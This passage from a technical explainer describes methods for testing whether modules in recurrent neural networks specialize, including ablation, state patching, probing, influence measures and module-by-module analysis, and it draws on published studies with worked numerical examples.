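The redundant network has perfect scores, but they come from losses of two points, which could be noise. If removing both modules costs 48 points on each subtask, then either module alone can perform both subtasks almost as well as the full network. Dividing a − b by the 48 points that the network can lose, instead of by a + b, keeps such small losses from producing high scores. Module A then scores 0.85 in the divided network and 0.04 in the redundant one. The journal version of Béna and Goodman's study also uses a difference, after rescaling each score so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1.

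With more than two modules, the analyst should also remove them in pairs, and then remove all but one. Removing a single module shows whether the network needs it, but the analyst has to remove all the others to see whether it can do its job alone. The tests on RIMs that dropped one module at a time therefore could not rule out redundancy.

The analyst also has to choose what replaces the missing state. The rest of the network may never have met a module full of zeros, and can fail for reasons unrelated to the module's job. An average state or one from another input is usually safer. (In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, zeroing and patching pointed to different modules as the holder of a maze's path.)

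### Compensation and lost messages

Ablation can also mislead because removing one module can change what the others contribute. In another invented example, the output is the sum of A's contribution, 6, and B's contribution, which is always minus one third of A's, so the output is 6 − 2 = 4. Removing A also makes B's contribution 0, so the output falls from 4 to 0, which understates A's contribution of 6.

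Researchers have studied such effects mainly in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures compensation by summing the changes in later layers' contributions after an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that compensation makes ablation an unreliable measure of a component's role, though ablation usually still identifies the most important components because compensation is incomplete.

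Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest that the other components often already oppose the damaged ones in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than switching it on. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, they gradually moved one or two important components from their values on one statement toward their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, and 52 of those opposed the shifted components. The same technique would suit a modular recurrent network. If B's contribution changes linearly as A's state moves toward another typical state, B was probably already responding to A in the intact network.

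Losing a message can also cause the opposite error, making a module look responsible for a subtask it doesn't do. In the digit task, removing module A also removes the odd-or-even bit that B needs, so the network may name the wrong digit half the time even if B still recognizes its own digit perfectly. Béna and Goodman avoid this by training a new readout to name both digits from the intact modules' states before masking one module. Their measure shows which module holds information about each digit, but not how the network's own output uses that information.

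### Patching states between inputs

Patching avoids empty states and tests what a module contributes to a particular answer. The best pairs of inputs differ in only one subtask. If the modules are functionally independent, patching the module for that subtask should completely change that subtask's answer and not affect the other answer.

The running-total network from the first section shows what failure looks like. Suppose the totals for p and q are 4 and 7, and we patch A's state from an input whose totals are 10 and 7:

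| Input to the modules | Totals before patching A | Totals after patching A |
|---|---|---|
| p to A, q to B | 4 and 7 | 10 and 7 |
| p + q to A, p − q to B | 4 and 7 | 7 and 10 |

In the second arrangement, the total for p moves only halfway to its new value, and the total for q changes even though it was the same for both inputs. One pair of inputs is not enough for this test, because if the patch comes from an input with totals of 10 and 1, A holds 11 in both cases and patching it has no effect.

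A patch can also combine states that never occur together, such as one module's state from the end of a maze and another's from the start. Taking the patched state from the same time step of a run on a similar input reduces this risk.

### Probing for the other module's variables

A probe can test whether module B holds information about A's subtask. If the probes tried can't read A's variable from B, that is fairly good evidence that the modules are separate, though a more powerful probe might succeed. A successful probe is weaker evidence that the modules share a job, as the probes of HRM showed.

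Legitimate messages also limit how low a probe's accuracy can go. In the digit task, if a module receives only whether the other digit is odd or even, a probe of that module can identify the digit 20% of the time, because five digits remain possible. Chance is 10%, so the probe scores 0.11 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. A network that divides the task exactly as intended would therefore score about 0.89 for specialization rather than 1.

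Probing an untrained network with the same wiring provides another baseline. Random recurrent weights often preserve a lot of information about the input, so a probe can succeed before the modules have learned anything.

### Measuring influence between modules

To measure dynamical independence with the test from the first section, the analyst replaces module A's state with states it reached on other inputs and records how far module B's next state moves. Dividing this distance by how far B's next state moves when B's own previous state is replaced gives A's relative influence on B. For example, if B's next state moves 0.2 when A's state is replaced and 2.0 when B's own state is replaced, A's relative influence is 0.1.

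Large weights don't guarantee a large influence. If a tanh unit in B receives input from a unit in A through a weight w, a small change in A's unit changes B's unit by w(1 − h²) times as much, where h is the new value of B's unit. For w = 0.5, this factor is 0.5 when h is 0 but only about 0.05 when h is 0.95. The analyst should therefore measure influence using states from real runs. The measurement should cover several steps, because A can also affect B through a third module or through the network's output.

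Modules can have zero influence on each other and still not do separate jobs, as with the modules that hold p + q and p − q. One module can also strongly influence another by sending it a single useful bit, without mixing the subtasks.

### Repeating the tests with a control

Identical modules can swap subtasks from one training run to the next. If module A handles subtask 1 in half of the runs and subtask 2 in the rest, averaging its losses across runs makes it look as if A handles both, even when each run divides the subtasks well. The analyst should match modules to subtasks within each run before averaging, and use separate data for matching and scoring.

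The control is an ordinary network of the same size, with its units divided into arbitrary groups. If removing those groups gives scores similar to those from removing modules, the imposed structure is not responsible for the specialization.

A low score can mean that the jobs overlap, or that they are divided along boundaries other than the designer's. To tell these apart, the analyst can search for other divisions of the state, as Saha and colleagues did in ordinary recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They looked for parts that served either of two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They then set each part to zero at every step. Their score for double dissociation is 0 if there is none.

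| Type of unit | Groups of units | Rotated combinations | General linear combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Even the best regrouping of tanh units scored only 0.08. If rotated combinations of units separate the jobs in a modular network but its modules don't, the network divides the work in a way that doesn't match its modules. Because these searches are flexible, their results should be checked on fresh test data, as Saha and colleagues did.

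### How few connections it takes

In their 2021 experiments, Béna and Goodman tested how few connections two modules must have between them before they specialize. They measured how modular the wiring was with a standard score called Q. For two equal, densely connected modules that keep a fraction p of the possible connections between them,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection is present and 0.5 when none remain between the modules. At Q = 0.35, where 18% of the connections between the modules remain, the modules specialized little or not at all.

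The modules' independence was measured in three ways. The first was to train a new readout, with a narrow bottleneck, to recognize each digit from a single module. The second was to learn a mask that kept only the weights needed for one digit. The third was to hold one digit fixed, change the other, and check how similar each module's states remained. The mask measure began to rise at around Q = 0.4, when 11% of the connections remained. The other two rose only above Q = 0.49, when about 1% remained. Q is a poor guide to how many connections remain near its maximum, because the small rise from 0.40 to 0.49 represents an elevenfold cut.

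The journal version replaces the mask with ablation and finds the same pattern in modules of 25 units, where 1% is about six connections in each direction. All three measures rise sharply only near the maximum of Q. Because the measures agree, the finding is less likely to depend on one definition of specialization. However, all three examine what the states contain, and none involves removing a module and scoring the network's original answers. Networks with fewer connections were also less accurate, partly because they had fewer weights.

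Specialization can also change from step to step, which a test at the final step alone would miss. Modules with many connections between them specialized until they first exchanged messages, then immediately lost much of their specialization. When the images were noisy, the loss continued over later steps, probably because further messages added useful information. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules began to represent it.

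The measures may also miss some forms of specialization. When the readouts competed and one module made most of the decisions, the other supplied context. This is arguably a division of labor, but it scores poorly on specialization.

### Learned modules against perfect ones

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how far trained modules fall short of a perfect division by creating data with known rules. In the recurrent version, one of R rules is chosen at random at each step, and rule c updates a state:

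s_n = A_c s_(n-1) + B_c x_n

The network receives the input x_n and the number of the rule, and has to predict a weighted sum of the state. Because the rules take turns updating one state, the modules resemble the shared schemata in SCOFF more than separate parts of memory. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32. The comparison included four types of network with about the same number of parameters:

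| Network | What determines each module's share of the result |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Not applicable, since there are no modules |
| Modular | Learned from the input and the rule number |
| Modular-op | Learned from the rule number alone |
| GT-Modular | Set in advance, with one module per rule |

Collapse and specialization have separate measures. One collapse score is 1 − R × p_min, where R is the number of modules and p_min is the least-used module's share of use. With four modules, a minimum share of 5% gives 0.8, and equal use gives 0. One specialization score is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, or how much knowing the rule reduces uncertainty about the module. This score is 0 when rules and modules match perfectly and 1 when the choice of module is unrelated to the rule. With two modules and two equally common rules, each sent to its own module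 90% of the time, the score is 0.47. Choosing modules uniformly at random gives a collapse score of 0 but a specialization score of 1, the worst possible, so equal use is not evidence that the modules have specialized.

Across about 20,000 networks, recurrent and otherwise, those with perfect assignments usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that learned their own assignments usually beat undivided ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, undivided networks did about as well, or sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules grew. Giving the assignment mechanism only the rule number helped a little, but the result was still far from perfect.

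The shortfall comes from training, because a network that learns its assignments can represent the perfect solution with enough capacity, and these networks had plenty of examples, with fresh data at every training step. However, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie did not tune the settings of each type of network, and their networks combined modules using soft weights instead of hard choices. Better training might therefore narrow the gap. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* analyzes linear modules mathematically and also finds that a modular design does not guarantee specialization.

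### Training modules apart

If the task loss doesn't separate the modules, a designer can add a loss that does. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained ordinary recurrent networks with their units assigned to two groups, but cut no connections. The total loss was

L = task loss + λ₁ × (sum of squared weights)/2 + λ₂ × I(A; B)

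where I(A; B) is the mutual information between the two groups' states. A second network estimates it by learning to distinguish pairs of states from the same moment from randomly shuffled pairs. The better it can do this, the more information the groups share. The two networks train in alternation.

One task was to remember two bits, each switched on or off by pulses. Tomoda and colleagues measured separation by how much more strongly each group's activity correlated with one bit than with the other. The score averaged 0.62 with the extra loss and 0.07 without it. In both cases, all 20 networks gave the right output more than 90% of the time, the threshold for solving the task, so the extra loss did not visibly reduce accuracy. In a second task, networks had to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. The separation score was 0.49, and the outputs explained about 97% of the variation in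 the true signals.

The scores varied a lot between runs, and in 10 of the 20 runs on the memory task the wiring did not become clearly modular. In a failed run that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one group had fallen nearly silent while the other handled both bits. A silent group shares almost no information with the other, so this kind of collapse keeps the extra loss low. Collapse is therefore worth measuring whenever training penalizes shared information.

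The penalty also can't separate p and q into different modules reliably if they are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. In that case p + q and p − q are independent too, so modules that hold the sum and the difference get the same penalty as modules that hold p and q. The penalty does work for two independent bits with values of −1 and 1. Their sum is 2 or −2 exactly when their difference is 0, so modules that held the sum and the difference would share information.

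Removing the penalty on squared weights had little effect on what the groups did in the signal task. The separation score was still 0.46, but Q for the wiring fell from 0.088 to 0.013, so the groups specialized with almost no modular wiring.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* describes a different kind of loss, tested on image networks that are not recurrent. For each image, only the most active of four modules in a layer stays on. One loss term makes this choice more decisive, and another spreads the choices evenly among the modules to prevent collapse onto a few of them. The mutual information between image classes and modules rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a possible 1.39. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%, but it did not fall on a second set of images.

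The ablations show why a control matters. Each class was assigned to the module that was most active for it. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on a class fell when its own module or another class's module was removed.

| Network and layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | (a − b)/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 0.33 |
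| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 0.20 |
| Sparse competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 0.20 |

In the second layer, removing a group of units did more damage to its own classes than to other classes, by 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without it. Much of that difference probably comes from the way classes were assigned, since removing the most active group is likely to do the most damage in any network. In the third layer, the difference was about 18 points with competition and 7 without it, which is much better evidence that competition made the groups specialize.

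The modules also had to compete while the network learned. When all modules stayed active during training, their activity still matched the classes, but the chosen module could not work reliably alone. Modules trained one at a time worked less well together than alone. In one network, switching on all four lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%.

### When imposed structure has worked

Béna and Goodman identified the best-supported conditions for specialization in recurrent networks. Their modules specialized when each received its own input, the two inputs varied separately, and very few connections joined the modules. Specialization was stronger when the inputs were letters from two different sets, because learning to recognize one set helped less with recognizing the other. It also increased when the modules had few units or had to pass their results through a narrow bottleneck before the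 readout.

Modules can also separate without sparse wiring. Penalizing shared information separated two groups in some fully connected networks, and Ichikawa and Kaneko's modules divided their work when one ran at a speed that suited the task. Both results come from small networks on tasks that divide obviously in two. There is no comparable evidence for block-diagonal recurrence, and learned assignment of rules to modules fell well short even when the network was told which rule applied.

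The evidence for these recurrent designs does not yet show double dissociation. Béna and Goodman tested states with new readouts; Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie measured which modules the network used; and Tomoda and colleagues measured correlations. None of them removed each module during a run and scored the network's own answers on each subtask.

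## Analyzing a trained network module by module

If a network's modules are truly separate, an analyst can study them one at a time. For example, in a network of six modules, each with ten units that are either on or off, each module has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, which makes 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 module states. The whole network has 2⁶⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁸. A program that checked a million states per second would take 6 milliseconds to check the modules separately and about 37,000 years to check the whole network.

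The work saved by analyzing modules separately shrinks quickly as they communicate more. If a module receives b bits from the others at each step, the analyst has to examine each of its states under 2ᵇ possible messages.

| Bits each module receives | Cases to examine in all six modules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,144 |
| 1 | 12,288 |
| 10 | 6.3 million |
| 32 | 26 trillion |
| 50 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

At 50 bits, each module receives the complete state of the other five, and studying the modules separately takes six times as much work as studying the whole network. Even at 32 bits, the limit for discrete messages with 16 codes and eight segments, the same program would run for ten months. These are worst cases, since a trained network may use only a few of the messages it could send. It therefore helps to record which ones occur on real inputs.

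The lists of module states also don't show how the states combine. Modules that share an input may never visit most combinations. If the readout adds up one contribution from each module, 6,144 contributions are enough to calculate any output, but a readout that compares or multiplies modules depends on which states occur together.

The count assumes that each unit is either on or off, but units in real networks usually hold fractional values. The analyst therefore needs a justified way to group these values into a few states.

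### Three states for each unit

Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, prove that a three-state automaton can replace each unit in a cascade of tanh units with positive recurrent weights, so n units together need at most 3ⁿ states. These cascades recognize the star-free languages and no other regular languages. The result also requires a neutral input, which can occur any number of times, at any point, without affecting the output. For example, "stayed in place" is neutral for a network that reports whether a robot is at its goal.

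The three states come from the values at which a unit can settle. Under a constant input v, a unit with recurrent weight w repeatedly replaces its value x with tanh(wx + v). A fixed point is a value that this update leaves unchanged. There is only one if w is at most 1, but there can be up to three if w is larger. In that case, two boundaries always separate them:

−√(1 − 1/w) and +√(1 − 1/w)

The slope of the update at a fixed point x is w(1 − x²), which equals 1 at these boundaries. Fixed points outside the boundaries attract nearby values, and a fixed point between them repels nearby values. For w = 2, the boundaries are at −0.71 and 0.71, and without input the fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96.

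The construction has four steps:

1. Start from any state of the network and apply the neutral input repeatedly. The first unit settles, then the second, and so on along the cascade.
2. Label each unit low, middle or high, according to where it settles.
3. Treat states with the same labels as one state. Their first units settle at the same value, so their second units end up with the same input and also settle at the same value, and so on. Because the neutral input can't affect the output, the original states must also lead to the same outputs.
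4. To find which labels follow an ordinary input, take any state with the current labels, apply the input and label the result.

States that lead to the same outputs sometimes get different labels in step 2. The construction then uses one set of labels for all of them.

A single unit with w = 2 shows why the neutral input matters. Suppose an input of 0 is meant to be neutral. Starting from 0.2, the unit moves through 0.38, 0.64, 0.86 and 0.94 toward 0.96, so its label is high. A unit already at 0.96 has the same label. An input of −3 sends both to the low state. But an input of −0.6 takes the first unit to −0.20, from which it settles low, and the second to 0.87, from which it settles high, so the label no longer determines what happens next. When −0.6 is a possible input, 0 isn't neutral, because a run of zeros before the −0.6 would change the first unit's result.

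Knorozova and Ronca's paper is purely theoretical and includes no automaton extracted from a trained network. Its conditions exclude most of the designs described so far, because LSTMs and GRUs have gates, and the published IndRNNs mostly used ReLU and developed some negative recurrent weights. The conditions also require that the output be one of a set of separate categories and that the network compute its function exactly on sequences of any length. An analyst with a suitable network could at least test the neutral input by inserting long runs of it at different points and checking whether the output ever changes.

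Even then, the descriptions of the units can be large. If every unit reads all the units before it, the analysis must examine each of the tenth unit's three states under 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of the other units' states. Describing all ten units takes 88,572 entries for each input, more than the 59,049 states of the whole cascade. If each unit reads at most two others, 270 entries are enough. The saving depends on sparse connections as well as on the small number of states.

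The theorem is also useful before training, because it gives a minimum number of units for a task. If a task has a neutral input and needs 1,000 states, the network needs at least seven units, since six have at most 3⁶ = 729 states. Reporting the sign of a running total of −1s, 0s and 1s can require unlimited memory, so no number of units is enough for that task.

### One module for each known variable

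Another approach is to give each module a known variable from the start, so that the analyst doesn't have to discover what the module is for. Researchers who study time series do this to find out which measurements help predict which others. Series A is said to Granger-cause series B if A's past improves predictions of B beyond what the pasts of B and the other recorded series allow. (This isn't proof of causation, since an unrecorded series could drive both.)

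*Neural Granger Causality* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate LSTM for each time series. Each of these component-wise LSTMs reads the past of every series but predicts only one. In a single network that predicts every series, the weights from series A feed hidden units that serve all the outputs, so it is hard to tell from those weights whether A affects B but not C. Separate networks also avoid coupling through a common loss or readout.

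To find out which inputs a network needs, Tank and colleagues penalize the weights from each series as a group:

loss = prediction error + λ × (‖W_1‖ + ‖W_2‖ + …)

W_j lists all the weights from series j into the LSTM's gates and candidate content, ‖W_j‖ is the length of that list as a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After each gradient step, training shrinks every list:

W_j ← max(0, 1 − s/‖W_j‖) W_j

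Here s is λ times the step size. With s = 0.1, a list of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4, and a list of length 0.08 becomes exactly zero. A series whose weights are all zero cannot affect the prediction. But nonzero weights don't prove that a series affects the prediction, because their effects could cancel.

*Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025) applies the same approach to the xLSTM. It notes that the component-wise design needs V networks for V series, whereas testing every pair with its own network would need V².

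Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, instead assign a module to each input variable. All the modules help predict one target, such as air pollution. Module n makes its own forecast μ_n, and attention gives it a weight π_n, so the final forecast is

ŷ = π_1 μ_1 + π_2 μ_2 + …

The weights add up to 1. A variable's importance is its average share of the credit, which depends on its weight and how well its forecast fits the true value. If two modules have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the second module's forecast makes the true value four times as likely as the first's does, the second variable gets 1.2 / (0.7 + 1.2) = 63% of the credit. Attention over time similarly shows which past steps mattered for each variable.

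This network, called IMV-LSTM, comes in two versions. In IMV-Tensor, the modules are parallel LSTMs that don't interact until the network combines their forecasts, so each module's state is guaranteed to come from one variable. In IMV-Full, each module computes its candidate content from its own variable, but the gates depend on every variable and the whole hidden state. The gates can therefore bring information about other variables into a module, although Guo and colleagues argue that the modules stay specific to their variables because gates only scale what is already there. For example, if the candidate content for wind is always 1 and its input gate opens only when it rains, the wind module's state records rain.

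A newer design described in *An Introduction to Stochastic Deep Learning* combines separate input modules with predictions of every series. Each series i has its own hidden value:

x_i,t = g(x_i,t-1, y_i,t-1) + noise,  y_t = β + B x_t + noise

Here y_t holds the observed series, β is a constant and g is a neural network that all the series share. Row i of the matrix B gives the weight of each hidden value in the prediction of series i. These weights are easy to interpret, but the prediction is a sum of separate effects, so the model can't represent one series changing another's effect.

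### Checking the readings against known systems

Tank and colleagues tested whether these methods recover the right links in two simulated systems, each with 20 time series. One was Lorenz-96, a simplified model of climate dynamics in which the change in each variable depends on its own value and those of three neighbors. The other was a linear system in which each series depended on itself and three others chosen at random. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a true link ranks above a false one. Random guessing would score 50.

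| Method | Lorenz-96, 250 steps | Lorenz-96, 1,000 steps | More chaotic Lorenz-96, 1,000 steps | Linear, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component-wise LSTM | 81.3 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 97.6 |
| Component-wise network without recurrence | 86.6 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 98.4 |
| IMV-Full | 63.7 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary LSTM, leaving out one series | 47.9 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 50.5 |

For the last row, Tank and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on all the series, then retrained it with one left out and measured how much the error rose. This method did no better than guessing. They suggest that the LSTMs overfitted the small data sets and that the remaining series often carried the missing information.

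All four methods used a separate network for each predicted series, so that division can't explain the differences between them. The penalty on the input weights is a more likely explanation. The comparison also doesn't test IMV-Tensor, whose modules are fully separate.

The component-wise LSTM also did well on a harder test. It ranked links better than three earlier methods on each of five simulated gene networks, which had 100 genes and only 966 time points each.

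*Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the variable-wise design, reports a less favorable result. The simulated target depended on variables 2 and 3 out of ten. The component-wise LSTM ranked variables 7, 6, 0, 3 and 1 highest, missing variable 2. The variable-wise network ranked variables 3 and 2 first, each with an importance of 0.18, but gave 0.17 to variable 8, which had no influence. An analyst who didn't already know which variables mattered couldn't have identified them from these scores.

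Each group's design did best in that group's own tests, so neither is clearly better in general. The settings also matter. In *Neural-GC*, the published code for the component-wise networks, Covert, Tank and colleagues warn that the strength of the penalty can be difficult to choose, and that training without the penalty first can lead to a different result. The ranking scores in the table cover a range of strengths, so they don't show how well an analyst would do with the single strength chosen in practice.

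On real data, importance can also shift between variables that carry similar information. For air pollution in Beijing, the 2018 network relied most on dew point, with an importance of 0.38, while the 2019 networks relied more on wind speed, pressure, snow and rain. Guo and colleagues explain that dew point and pressure are correlated, so pressure alone is enough for a good forecast. Importance therefore describes what one network uses, and a low value doesn't mean that a variable is irrelevant.

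Guo and colleagues tested the importance values by keeping only the top half of the variables and retraining. IMV-Tensor's error went from 24.3 to 24.1 on air pollution and from 156.3 to 157.6 on the output of a solar plant. When the variables were chosen by their correlation with the target instead, the errors were 24.8 and 162.0. The importance values could therefore identify variables that could be dropped with little effect on error, but this test provides little evidence about whether they ranked the remaining variables correctly.

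### What separation costs in accuracy

These studies show how much separating the gates increases forecasting error, but not how much the division increases it compared with an ordinary LSTM, because none of them reports an ordinary LSTM's error. The table gives forecasting errors (lower is better), which aren't directly comparable between years.

| Data | Shared gates, 2018 | Separate modules, 2018 | Shared gates, 2019 | Separate modules, 2019 |
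|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 24.79 | 25.15 | 24.47 | 24.29 |
| Solar plant | 157.2 | 159.9 | 157.3 | 156.3 |

Full separation raised the error by 1–2% in 2018 and slightly lowered it in 2019, so it did little harm to accuracy on these tasks. In 2019, both versions had lower errors than a more conventional LSTM with attention, which had errors of 25.3 and 163.3.

The component-wise LSTM forecast air pollution much less accurately than a standard statistical model in the 2018 comparison, with an error of 83.6 against 42.5. The penalty may be partly responsible, because it shrinks useful weights along with useless ones. Covert and colleagues' code can train another network on only the selected inputs to remove this bias.

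### An order of work

For a network whose modules don't come with known variables, the analyst can proceed in four stages.

The first step is to confirm that the modules are independent, using the wiring to identify which modules could affect each other and the influence tests from the previous section to find which of them do. Modules that constantly exchange large messages are better treated as one module.

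The second step is to describe each module alone. For a small module, the description can be a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. For a larger one, the analyst can record the states it visits and group those that lead to the same later behavior, as the three-state construction does. For a diagonal unit, the description can start with the unit's memory length.

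In the third step, the analyst lists the messages that modules send, patches messages from the run on one input into the run on another, and works out what each message changes in the receiving module. The analyst can model this step on the test by He and Wu of whether a message carried a name or a finished answer.

Fourth, the analyst recombines the descriptions and checks that they predict the whole network. To do this, the analyst writes a program that follows them, gives it new inputs, and compares its outputs and module states with the network's. The analyst can reset the program to the network's true state before every step to find which description is wrong, and can also let it run freely to see whether small errors build up. If each of six descriptions is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all six are right at a given step 94% of the time, but they all stay right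 for 50 steps only 5% of the time.

The program also needs a simple baseline, such as predicting that a module's state won't change. For a clockwork module with a period of 8, that prediction is correct at least 87.5% of the time, because the module keeps its state at seven steps out of eight. The inputs should include longer sequences than those used to write the descriptions, and some runs should include patches. A description that predicts the effect of a patch is less likely to reflect only correlations in the data.

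He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that accounts of a system's task, algorithm and physical parts must agree, and that a disagreement calls for further investigation. If the recombined program fails, the analyst can find the faulty description by replacing one real module at a time with its description while the other real modules keep running.

### Separate modules with distributed contents

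This procedure can stall at the second stage, because a module may be completely separate while the information inside it is spread over all its units. Each component-wise LSTM, for example, has a known job and a readable list of inputs. But in the Lorenz-96 tests each also had 100 hidden units, and the list doesn't explain how those units turn the inputs into a forecast. Even if each unit could only be on or off, together they would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far more than the undivided network at the start of this section.

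The Hierarchical Reasoning Model presents the same difficulty. Patching showed which module held the solution to a Sudoku, but the directions that probes found inside the modules were causally unimportant. Even a full map of the connections might not help. As He and colleagues point out, biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone hasn't explained the worm's behavior.

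A job can also be split across modules that are easy to describe. In the sum-and-difference network from the first section, each module has a short, exact description, and the recombined program predicts every output. But to change only p's total, an analyst would have to change both modules by equal amounts. So modules can pass the recombination check, which shows that their descriptions are accurate, and still be the wrong parts for the analyst's question.
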